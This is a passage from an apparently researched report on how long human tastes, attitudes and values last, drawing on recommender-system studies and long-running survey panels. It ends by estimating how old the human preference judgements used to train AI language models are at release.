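Here, σ² is the speed of drift, δ is the time that has passed, d is the number of dimensions in the model's description of taste, and C is the model's uncertainty about the person's taste at the start. Because the formula compares drift with uncertainty, halving that uncertainty would halve the half-time, even if the person's taste changed at the same speed.

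The reported speeds of drift add to the doubt, because the speed for films is about 60 times the speed for users even though films have the longer half-time. This could be because the model was far less certain about films, which had about 12 ratings each, compared with about 142 for each user, or the paper may list the two speeds in the wrong order. Either way, the figure of 3.12 years is only loose evidence that taste in films changes over years.

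Chang and colleagues also made a simpler and more useful comparison, with a standard model that ignores dates and so counts an old rating as much as a new one. They used three sets of film ratings, the shortest covering about seven years. In predicting the next week's ratings, the standard model's typical error was 6 to 11% larger than their own model's. This gap may overstate how much ignoring dates worsens predictions, because two of the three rival models that used dates did worse than the one that ignored them. Treating film tastes as fixed for years therefore seems to make predictions somewhat worse but still useful.

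Ignoring changes in taste can reduce prediction accuracy only slightly on average but much more for some people. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) found that tracking each user's changes improved predictions mostly for users whose tastes had drifted, according to its model.

### Why recommendations go stale within days

Companies update recommender systems far more often than years-long tastes would seem to require. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes systems that load updated models every hour. Pinterest, a site where people save images, retrains the model that orders its home page twice a week, according to *TransAct* (2023). In a live test, a new version that reacted to people's latest actions increased how many images they saved by 11%. When Pinterest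 stopped retraining it, the advantage shrank over two weeks.

*TransAct* attributes this to changes in users' behaviour. But behaviour can change without any change in what a person likes, for example because there are new things to choose from, something is suddenly popular, or the person has a new project that week.

Music recommendations probably get worse without retraining mainly because of new items and trends. *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (2019) trained a range of algorithms on two months of data and tested them over the next ten days, with and without daily retraining. Without retraining, a list of 20 recommendations included something the person went on to choose 2 to 8% less often for a web shop and 18 to 50% less often for a music dataset. The paper warns against comparing the two datasets directly, but suggests that music has more short-lived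 trends.

These drops in hit rate don't measure how much the listeners' tastes changed. With the same listeners over the same ten days, one algorithm's hit rate fell by 18% and another's by 50%, and it's hard to believe that listeners lost half of their musical taste in that time. The algorithms work from what a person has played in the current session, so they have no long-term profile of that person that could become outdated, only information about which songs are available and which ones people play together.

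Other studies also find large changes in items' popularity and relevance. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2021) compared which items were popular at different times in three datasets, and found larger differences between times that were further apart. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter for Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles and other content. The filter removes items that newer ones have replaced or that have lost their relevance, and over two years it cut users' complaints about stale content by 54.9%. An item can lose its relevance while the preference behind it lasts. For example, a football fan has no use for a match preview after the match, but still likes football.

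To isolate the part that comes from users, researchers have to keep the items the same. *SCaLRec* (2026) did this with a system that recommends places to visit. In one test, the system ranked current candidates using an out-of-date numerical summary. In another, the list of candidates was also out of date. Accuracy fell steadily in both tests as the information got older, but it fell faster in the second, so the old candidates caused part of the loss there.

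Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest numbers in *PinnerFormer*. They predicted which images Pinterest users would save or look at closely over 14 days, and varied only how often the system updated its profile of each user. A prediction counted as correct if fewer than ten of a million random images fitted the profile better than the image the person chose. They ran this test on two models, one trained to predict a user's next action and the other to predict actions up to four weeks ahead.

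| Updates to the user's profile | Correct, next-action model | Correct, four-week model |
|---|---|---|
| None for 14 days | 19.8% | 22.9% |
| Once a day | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| After every action | 25.1% | 26.4% |

All three rows involve the same people choosing the same images, so new images can't explain much of the difference. When its profile was frozen for two weeks, the four-week model lost 13% of the accuracy it had with constant updating. The next-action model lost 21%, so here too the size of the drop depended partly on the model.

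Most of the loss came early. With daily updates, a profile was one to two days old when the system used it, and that delay accounted for 60% of the four-week model's loss. A frozen profile was a week old on average. If tastes changed at a steady rate, the loss should have grown roughly in line with the profile's age, and most of it should have come after the first two days. A quick drop followed by a slower decline looks more like passing interests. For example, someone choosing bathroom tiles tonight may be planning a birthday party by the weekend.

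That leaves little for changes in taste to explain. Going from daily updates to none lowered the four-week model's accuracy by about 6%, and some of this must also come from projects that lasted a few days. The comparison isn't exact because, as Pancha and colleagues point out, frequent updates test how well a profile predicts a specific action, while the frozen profile tests longer-term interests. Still, 6% is a reasonable upper estimate of how much accuracy this system lost to changing tastes over two weeks. No such estimate exists for the music data, but trends and new songs could plausibly account for most of the fall there.

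Frequent retraining can also do harm if it makes a system forget tastes that will return. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes testing retrained models on both how well they keep old patterns and how quickly they learn new ones. For example, a music service that retrains only on January's listening may suit January well but have to relearn listeners' taste for Christmas songs every December.

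### Probably years, on thin evidence

The best estimate from this evidence is that a taste for particular pictures or films usually lasts between one and five years. The lower end of that range comes from the calculation with faces and shapes, and the film ratings make a figure of several years plausible. Interest in a trend or project can end within days, and a liking for songs from one's youth may last for life.

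The evidence gets weaker as the interval gets longer. A gap of one or two weeks is too short to show much change. The five-month evidence comes from nine people, and the two-year evidence from four. The film records cover much longer periods, but people mostly rated each film once, so researchers must infer changes in taste from ratings of different films. Recommender data covers vast numbers of people, but it records what they chose from a changing selection, which is only indirect evidence of what they like.

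None of these studies is about the style of a chatbot's replies, the kind of taste that matters most for training one. The test in which ten people judged pairs of replies again after three days is more relevant, but three days is far too short to show how long such a taste lasts. A preference for short answers might last as long as a taste in films or pass as quickly as a fashion in music.

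## How long attitudes and values last

The evidence on how long attitudes and values last is much better than the evidence on tastes. Several countries run panel surveys, which repeatedly ask the same people the same questions over periods ranging from a few years to more than 30. That is long enough for people's views to change, whereas the retests of moral judgements described earlier ended within weeks. If someone changes an answer, later rounds show whether the new answer lasted.

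### Two models of how opinions change

Suppose a survey asks a woman how much she agrees, on a scale from 1 to 5, that working mothers can be as close to their children as other mothers. She answers 4 in 2006 and 2 in 2008. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) describes two models that predict different answers for 2010.

In the active updating model, people start from their last answer and adjust it in response to what has happened since. The best prediction for 2010 is therefore her 2008 answer, 2. Her 2006 answer doesn't improve the prediction, because her 2008 answer already includes any useful information from it.

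In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline that formed before the survey began. Recent news, a mood or a misread question temporarily moves answers away from it. If a person's two answers average 3, the best prediction of a later answer is also 3, because both answers are equally good evidence of the baseline.

A person can have a settled disposition without having a firm opinion. Someone whose answers have wavered between 2 and 4 for 20 years still fits this model. The models differ only in whether they predict that changes last, and testing that takes at least three survey rounds.

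Kiley and Vaisey combine the models in one equation, in which y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's answers in three successive rounds:

$$\text{predicted } y_3 = \alpha + \beta\left(\varphi\, y_2 + (1 - \varphi)\, y_1\right)$$

The weight φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally useful for predicting the third, as the settled dispositions model implies. It moves towards 1 if only the more recent answer matters. β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third, and is close to 0 if people answer at random. The constant α accounts for any shift that everyone shares.

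### Few lasting changes within four years

Kiley and Vaisey fitted this equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times, about two years apart. Many questions were about attitudes, for example to abortion, race or government spending, but some were about behaviour such as going to church. They found no evidence of active updating for 75 questions. For most of the 183, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, so an answer from two years earlier was only slightly more useful for predicting the latest answer than one from four years earlier.

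One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second rounds. If none had really changed their minds, about half would have switched back in the third round, because their first and second answers were equally likely to be the unusual one. Instead, 147 kept their new answer, 18 more than the expected 129. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that there is evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

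The estimate of 18 is probably too low, because it treats everyone who really changed their mind as someone who might have kept the new answer by chance, and so misses half of them. Suppose 37 of the 257 had really changed their minds and the other 220 were wavering. All 37 would have kept their new answer, along with half of the waverers, which makes 147. Counting all 37 gives a corrected share of 1.6%. Using their own method, Kiley and Vaisey estimate that less than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% on any. Even if these figures are doubled, lasting change over two years was uncommon.

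Random error also pulls φ towards 0.5, which is a more serious problem and one that Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Suppose everyone updates constantly, their real views correlate at 0.95 over two years, and the reliability of their answers is 0.6. The observed correlations would then be 0.57 between consecutive rounds and 0.54 between the first and third, giving a φ of about 0.55. That is typical for this survey, even though nobody in the example has a settled disposition.

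Slow updating and settled dispositions therefore look much the same over four years, but they would look very different over longer periods. If the updating in this example continued at the same rate, the correlation between people's original real views and their later ones would be 0.77 after ten years and 0.60 after 20. With settled dispositions, it would still be 1.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested the same 183 questions by fitting competing models to all three of each respondent's answers, instead of only predicting the third. They kept the three groups of respondents separate, which gave them 536 sets of data. A settled dispositions model did best in 71% of the sets and an active updating model in 16%, while neither model was clearly better in the rest. Even a very simple model, with fixed baselines,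 random error and the same average in every round, fitted 83% of the sets acceptably.

These results come from the same interviews, so they support settled dispositions less strongly than they appear to. Splitting the respondents into smaller groups also makes rare changes harder to detect. Because the test penalises complicated models, it tends to favour settled dispositions when the evidence for updating is weak.

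The evidence favoured active updating in all three groups on only three questions, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. Changes in behaviour may last longer than changes in opinion because they have more outside support. Someone who buys a gun will probably still have it two years later, and someone who starts going to a bar may make friends there.

### Lersch's objection

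Four years may be too short to see people change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures of attitudes, values and related characteristics from six long-running panels in five countries. Lersch's model gives each person a starting level and their own straight-line trend, with temporary ups and downs around it. The model is based on the idea that people keep adapting as they take on new roles and move into new surroundings. Early experiences can also have delayed effects. For example, a childhood event might influence a man's views on family life only once he has a family.

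In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report that Lersch's model did best for 297 of the 428 measures, the settled dispositions model for 112, and the active updating model for none. But people's lasting change was only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years on average.

A personal trend also doesn't show what caused it. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tested the role of life events more directly, using four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The events were marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. Keskintürk compared the change in people's answers after each event with the change expected without it, on 40 measures of political attitudes such as views on immigration and redistribution.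 None of the events had a substantial effect, and the results didn't depend much on people's age at the time or their interest in politics.

This is evidence against one part of Lersch's explanation, at least for politics. Life events may still change individuals, because the average effect could be zero if some new parents became more conservative and others became less so.

### How much people change

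Edelmann and colleagues argue that the dispute went wrong by asking whether people change. With enough people and enough time, a survey will detect some change on almost any question, so they measured how much there was. They fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven panels and split the variance in people's answers into three parts. One part comes from stable differences between people, another from people's trends over time, and the remainder is error or temporary fluctuation. Their measure ω leaves out the remainder:

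$$\omega = \frac{V_{\text{change}}}{V_{\text{change}} + V_{\text{stable}}}$$

The median ω was 0.094, so for a typical question, lasting change accounted for about 9% of the differences that weren't error or fluctuation. The highest ω was 0.26. Questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders tended to have a high ω, while questions about gender roles, civil liberties and religious identity tended to have a low one. The method can distinguish between questions that earlier tests put in the same category. For example, Kiley and Vaisey found active updating in people's confidence in both the press and religious leaders, but ω was 0.164 for the press and 0.049 for religious leaders.

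A small ω can still mean that people's positions shift noticeably. In the General Social Survey, the median was 0.069. With three evenly spaced interviews, someone on a straight-line trend is at their own midpoint in the second interview, so all of the measured change falls in the first and third. The variance from change in those two interviews is therefore 1.5 × 0.069, or 0.104, compared with 0.931 from stable differences. If people's trends are unrelated to their midpoints, the correlation between their real positions four years apart is:

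$$\frac{0.931 - 0.104}{0.931 + 0.104} \approx 0.80$$

The true correlation is probably higher, because a trend fitted to three unreliable answers partly follows their errors. Still, the example shows that "9% of the differences" doesn't mean "9% of people" or a 9% fall in the retest correlation.

The length of the panel also affects ω. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, ω usually fell, as expected if change builds up over time. This supports Lersch's criticism of short panels. But stable differences accounted for most of the variance even in decades-long panels, so Kiley and Vaisey were right that lasting change is usually small.

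On more than 80% of the General Social Survey's questions, lasting change made up a smaller share among college graduates than among other people, although most gaps were under two percentage points. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views more than it opens them to new information.

### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average attitude can shift even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Sociologists call this cohort (or generational) replacement. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey report that three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If support had fallen below 10% by then, it fell by an average of 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

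Generational replacement could produce much of a change like this. Suppose that 2% of adults die each year and as many young people replace them. If support for the law is 60 points lower among the newcomers than among those who died, average support falls by 1.2 points a year. But a 60-point gap is hard to sustain for 30 years, because those who die later come from generations that favoured the law less to begin with, so many people probably also changed their minds.

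Panels follow the same people over time, so they can separate individual changes of mind from generational replacement. Between 2006 and 2014, American opinion moved considerably on both gay marriage and the legalisation of marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found strong signs of active updating on gay marriage but only weak ones on marijuana. They conclude that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, whereas generational replacement was the main reason for the shift on marijuana. Their later test also found some updating on marijuana in at least one of the three groups.

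Gay marriage was an unusual issue. Barack Obama and other Democratic leaders came out in favour of it during those years, and some Republican leaders began to support it too. All six questions about gay rights showed active updating, including those on whether gay people should have the same freedom of speech as others. The method may even understate the change, because the constant α absorbs any movement that everyone shares, so the method detects updating only when some people move more than others.

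Answers can also change quickly because what the question refers to has changed. People's confidence in the executive branch of the federal government showed the strongest updating. In the group that answered in 2008, 2010 and 2012, φ was 0.95, so their answers from 2008 hardly helped to predict those from 2012. A new president had taken office between those years. In the group that answered only during Obama's presidency, φ was 0.57. Someone who trusted one president and not the next may have kept the same political views.

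Generational replacement makes a pooled reward model out of date, but not personal ones. Turnover among a product's users has the same effect but happens much faster, because people can stop using a product at any age.

### Dutch values over 12 years

Values should last longer than attitudes if values are the more general aims behind attitudes. Most research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Openness to change, which includes stimulation and independence, is opposite conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of power and achievement, is opposite self-transcendence, the concern for other people and the wider world.

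*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They were aged 16 to 84 at the start, and in seven rounds they rated how important aims such as "an exciting life" and "family security" were to them. The researchers combined the ratings into scores for nine values and subtracted each person's average, so each score shows how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values.

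They then calculated how well people kept their rank on each value. The table gives the average correlation across the nine values. The last column shows what the correlations would be if people's real positions changed at a constant rate.

| Time between answers | Observed correlation | With a constant rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| One year (2008 to 2009) | 0.532 | 0.532 |
| Two years (2009 to 2011, 2011 to 2013) | 0.529 and 0.541 | 0.523 |
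| Three years (2014 to 2017, 2017 to 2020) | 0.525 and 0.525 | 0.514 |
| Twelve years (2008 to 2020) | 0.441 | 0.441 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is already there after one year, and the next 11 years lower it by only 0.091. To find the constant rate, let s be the correlation between people's real positions one year apart. The observed correlation after one year is then rel × s, and after 12 years it is rel × s¹². Dividing the second by the first removes the reliability and leaves s¹¹:

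$$s = \left(\frac{0.441}{0.532}\right)^{1/11} \approx 0.983$$

The true correlation shrinks by about 1.7% a year and would be 0.81 after 12 years. The implied reliability is 0.532/0.983, or about 0.54. Leijen and colleagues give higher figures, 0.62 to 0.78, for how consistently people answered the questions about each value. That makes sense, because people gave those answers in a single sitting, in the same mood.

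The figure of 0.983 depends on several assumptions, including that reliability is the same in every round and that errors in different rounds are unrelated. If some people misread a question the same way every round, for example, their repeated mistake looks like a lasting value, and the reliability estimate is too high.

The estimate of 1.7% a year also assumes that the rate of change is constant. If part of people's values is permanent, as in the stability-and-change model, the rest must change faster at first than this figure suggests. The data don't show such an early drop. The correlations over one and three years alone give a yearly retention of 0.993, and those over three and 12 years give 0.981. Replacing the first one-year correlation with the other one in the data, 0.549 for 2013 to 2014, gives 0.980. These differences are small, but large enough that the third decimal place means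 little.

The calculation can't detect changes that happen and fade within the first year, because it counts them as error. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier work with an average retest correlation of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the true correlation falls to about 0.75 within two years. However, the paper also cites the studies behind the 0.56 figure as evidence that migration and raising children change people's values, so the participants may have been changing unusually fast. The studies also used other samples and questions.

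The people in the Dutch calculation may also be unusually stable. Leijen and colleagues included only those who answered in all seven rounds, which was 24% of the 6,700 who had answered in 2008. The people included had an average age of 50, compared with 46 for the original group, and were slightly better educated. If people whose lives were changing were more likely to drop out, 0.983 is too high.

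### Which values change

Leijen and colleagues also tested whether each person's priorities stayed in the same order (ipsative stability) by comparing their rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but individual correlations ranged from 1 to −0.97, almost a complete reversal. The average overstates how well people keep their own distinctive priorities, because part of it reflects priorities that nearly everyone shares. Most people rank benevolence high and stimulation low, so even two strangers' rankings would tend to agree to some extent.

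The values that matter most to people seem to change the least. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, gave 2,875 Australian adults sets of five values and asked them to pick the most and least important in each. The average correlation over two years was 0.55, close to the Dutch figures for the same interval despite the different method.

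Lake and colleagues then estimated the correlation separately at different levels of importance. For wealth and material power, it was 0.92 among people who cared about them a lot (around the 80th percentile) and 0.25 among those who cared less (around the 20th). Most other values followed the same pattern, though benevolence and security did not. If this holds more widely, a single retention figure understates the stability of people's strongest values and overstates that of the rest.

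Smallenbroek and Stanciu checked the Dutch results with a much larger sample from the same panel. They included people who had missed rounds, which gave them 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. They found that the average importance of universalism, which covers equality and world peace, rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, while that of stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.015. Over a decade, the averages shift by 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, which the rank-order correlations don't measure.

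### Younger people change more

In the Dutch panel, the average correlation over 12 years was 0.465 for Baby Boomers and 0.340 for Millennials, who were about 21 on average at the start. If everyone's answers had a reliability of 0.54, the yearly retention would be about 0.99 for Baby Boomers and 0.96 for Millennials. But there were only 106 Millennials, and their lower correlation may partly reflect less reliable answers rather than less stable values. Millennials' average priorities also changed more than those of older people, with security and benevolence becoming more important to them and stimulation and power less important.

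*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in Germany. The study used answers that 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978 gave to a national panel survey between 1990 and 2016. Few of them took part for the whole period, and on average they answered two or three times.

| Group of values | Correlation from age 21 to 23 | Correlation from age 42 to 46 |
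|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Conservation | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.35 | 0.56 |

All four correlations were higher in people's forties, even though twice as much time passed between answers. Over the 26 years, conservation rose by nearly 0.4 points on a four-point scale, and openness to change fell by slightly more than 0.4. Average priorities changed most between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep changing up to about age 40, which contradicts the common theory that they settle in early adulthood.

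Their other panel followed German peace activists and sympathisers, mostly highly educated, from an average age of 28 to 46. The main analysis included 242 people. Conservation rose here too, but openness to change dipped during participants' thirties and returned to its original level by their mid-forties. A study that ended during the dip would have wrongly suggested a permanent decline. Stability did not always increase with age in this group. The correlation for conservation fell from 0.69 between the first two rounds to 0.54 between the last two.

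It is hard to tell how much of this comes from getting older. Everyone in the German panels was born between 1965 and 1978, so they all grew older during the same events. For example, they were between about 30 and 43 during the 2008 financial crisis. In the Dutch data, Leijen and colleagues attribute most differences between age groups to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of them to age. A person's birth year and the date of the survey fix their age, so researchers can't separate the effects of age, generation and historical period without extra assumptions. If events of that period caused the changes, today's 25-year-olds may change differently.

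Some attitudes also become more stable with age. Of the 108 questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found updating, 22 showed a consistent age difference, and younger people usually updated more. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. But on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more. They may have had little reason to think about such questions when they were young.

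If most of a system's users are young, or if its judges are, that group's values are therefore likely to change faster than the figure of 0.983 indicates.

### War, migration and parenthood

Schwartz lists war, famine, economic crises and pandemics among the events that could change adults' values. The panels described here come from countries that were at peace at home, so their results, such as the average retention of 98% a year in the Netherlands, don't show how war would affect values.

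Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies that found changes in values after terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Lake and colleagues cite others on people who emigrated. However, Leijen and colleagues note that studies of such events typically measured values only twice, which is not enough to show whether a change lasted.

Economic conditions may affect values only temporarily. In Smallenbroek and Stanciu's data, people valued universalism less when unemployment was higher, and valued benevolence and achievement more when the economy was growing faster. Because recessions end, at least some of these shifts probably reverse.

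Another problem with studying migration and parenthood is that people partly choose them. Someone who emigrates may already have cared more about adventure than those who stayed. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that measured the values of English police trainees before training and nine months later. Its results suggested that people strengthen the values they already hold. Researchers therefore need to know how people's values were changing before they migrated or had children, as well as afterwards.

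The evidence on parenthood depends on what researchers measure. Keskintürk found no substantial effect of a first child on political attitudes, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite raising children as one of the experiences that can change values. Both could be right, since a new mother might care more about security and less about excitement while still voting for the same party and holding the same views on immigration.

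## How old the preference data is during training and deployment

Target age is the time between a human judgement and the moment a system acts on it. It starts at zero when the person makes the judgement and grows until the system is retired. A preference that lasts two years is stable enough for a system that acts on it after six months, but not for one that acts on it after five years.

Suppose a developer collects comparisons from January to June 2025. On 1 April, a paid judge compares two replies about how to sleep better and picks the shorter one. The developer starts training a new model in March, finishes at the end of August, tests it in September and releases it in October.

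| Date | Event | Age of her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | She picks the shorter reply | 0 |
| 30 June 2025 | The developer stops collecting comparisons | 3 months |
| 31 August 2025 | Training ends | 5 months |
| 1 October 2025 | The developer releases the model | 6 months |
| 1 January 2027 | The developer retires the model | 21 months |

Other judgements from the same six months are between three and nine months old at release. If the judges worked at an even pace, their average age is six months, which is half the collection window (three months) plus the three months from the end of collection to release.

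The collection window (January to June) and the training window (March to August) each last six months, but together they span only eight because they overlap. How much they overlap depends on when in training the developer needs the judgements.

### Preferences come in late

Training a language model has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This stage has usually taken most of the computing power. Human judgements come in mainly during the second stage, post-training, as Anthropic explains in its description of how it trains its models.

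A long pretraining run therefore doesn't have to make the preference data older. A nine-month run adds nine months to target age if the developer collects its comparisons before the run starts, and none if it collects them after the run ends.

A developer can also skip pretraining and build a new model on an old base model. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone. The judgements used to post-train GPT-5 could therefore be much newer than its base.

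That example also shows that post-training is no longer always a small final step. But much of the growth came from reinforcement learning, which can use automatic checks in mathematics and programming, so more post-training doesn't necessarily mean more human judgements.

Pretraining text contains preferences too, and they can be far older. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026 for the web pages its software gathered. A model trained on an opinion column from 2013 may pick up some of the attitudes its author held then. Target age doesn't measure this influence, because the column's author wasn't judging the model's replies.

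### How long training runs take

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. The estimate uses 38 models, each among the five largest by computing power when it came out.

Training time can't keep growing like this for long, because chips and training methods improve while a run is in progress. A developer with a fixed release date can start early with worse technology or start later with better technology and less time. If technology improves at a constant rate g and the run lasts for a time L, the amount of useful training is proportional to:

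$$L \times e^{-gL}$$

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that better methods make training three times as efficient each year and that better hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing power for the same money. Together they give a 4.05-fold improvement each year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.40. The best length is then 1/g, or about 0.715 years (8.6 months). A developer planning a longer run could get a better result by starting later.

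The nine-month limit is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach it around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029. New chips arrive in jumps, not smoothly as the model assumes, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this to change the result much. Competition gives developers another reason to finish sooner, so nine months is better treated as a rough ceiling than as a forecast of typical runs.

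Epoch AI also publishes the durations of individual runs. The dates are those of publication.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 days |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 days |
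| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 133 days |

Some of the best-known models don't fit a steady trend. If training runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year from GPT-4's 95 days, a comparable run in February 2025 would have taken about six months, but Grok 3's took three. Among these models, most of the growth happened before 2023. The list ends in July 2025, so it doesn't show whether runs have become longer since.

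Some training runs have lasted longer than nine months. OpenAI Five, a system that played a video game, trained for 296 days before its publication in 2019. But no language model in the list trained for longer than Falcon-180B, which took six months.

The final training run is only part of a model's development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to other work, such as experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If a developer collects preference comparisons for an early experiment and reuses them for the final model, the data will be older than the length of the final run suggests.

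Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, assuming that companies pay for the computing several months before a release. If that is right, even judgements that a developer collects during a model's development may be a few months old at release.

### The newest data is not the preference data

Two recent laws require developers to publish some dates. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, in ETO AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires them to give the period in which they collected their data and the dates they first used it. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of each general-purpose model's training data.

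The Californian disclosures are too broad to show how old the preference data is. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's data at once. It states that collection began in about 2018 and continues, and that the data was first used in 2021, so a preference judgement could be anywhere from a week to eight years old. The trade news site PYMNTS, in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only general descriptions.

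The European summaries are more useful because each covers one model or model family. The table combines the GPT-6 Astra summary with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Model | Latest date given for training data | Release in the EU | Gap |
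|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | About 10 months |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 weeks |

These gaps may overstate or understate the age of the preference data. Google's date is a "knowledge cut-off", which normally applies to the text that a model learned facts from, so judges could have compared Gemini's replies well after January 2025. GPT-6 Astra's newest data was four weeks old at release, but its preference data might include comparisons from years earlier. OpenAI also says only that "some data" dates from no later than 6 August, and doesn't give a date for the rest.

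The EU form has fields for the latest date of any training data and for the period of web crawling, but no separate field for the dates of human judgements. Google lists human-preference data, and OpenAI mentions data from experienced professionals and from people's use of ChatGPT, but neither gives dates. Developers can publish these dates elsewhere, such as in research papers, so their absence from the forms doesn't mean they are secret.

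AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, in their forms without saying which version they had used. Versions differ by date, so naming one would have shown how old the pages were. By the review's assessment, about 20 models had no summary. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

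OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer can respond to new preferences. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because some paying users preferred its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI (2026) says that this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5's version date is 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1's is 13 November 2025, so feedback on the withdrawal was at most about 14 weeks old when GPT-5.1 appeared.

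That is a best case in some respects, because users complained loudly about one well-known change. Their feedback also led to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which may not require new comparisons. The example shows that a large developer can act on new preferences within a few months, but not how much of its older preference data it replaces.

### How old judgements get into new models

A developer that reuses old comparisons can release a new model trained on old preferences. Suppose half of a model's comparisons are four months old at release and the other half, left over from an earlier model, are 30 months old. The comparisons' average age is 17 months. Replacing the older half with four-month-old comparisons would lower the average to four months without any other change to the training.

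Reusing a reward model has the same effect but is harder to notice. If a developer trains a reward model on judgements from early 2024 and uses it in early 2026 to score a new language model's replies, the new scores are based on two-year-old judgements. Reusing a reward model for long also has a technical drawback, because a new language model may write replies unlike any that the judges compared. The old reward model can then become less accurate even if people's preferences stay the same.

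Written guidelines can preserve even older decisions. Suppose a company decided in 2023 that replies about medicines should always end with a warning. In 2026, a paid judge who finds the warnings tiresome may still mark down a reply without one, because the guidelines require it. Her label is new, but it reflects the company's 2023 decision. The same is true when an AI judge applies the guidelines, except that no person then has the chance to object.

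It seems reasonable to measure a guideline's age from when people last seriously reconsidered it, not from when someone first wrote it. If the company had asked users in 2026 whether they still wanted the warnings, and they had said yes, the judgement would date from 2026 even though the wording was older. Changing only the wording would not make the judgement any newer.

The European summaries give no dates for reward models or guidelines either. Preference data could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a few months old at release, if the developer collects new judgements for each model, to several years old, if it keeps old ones.

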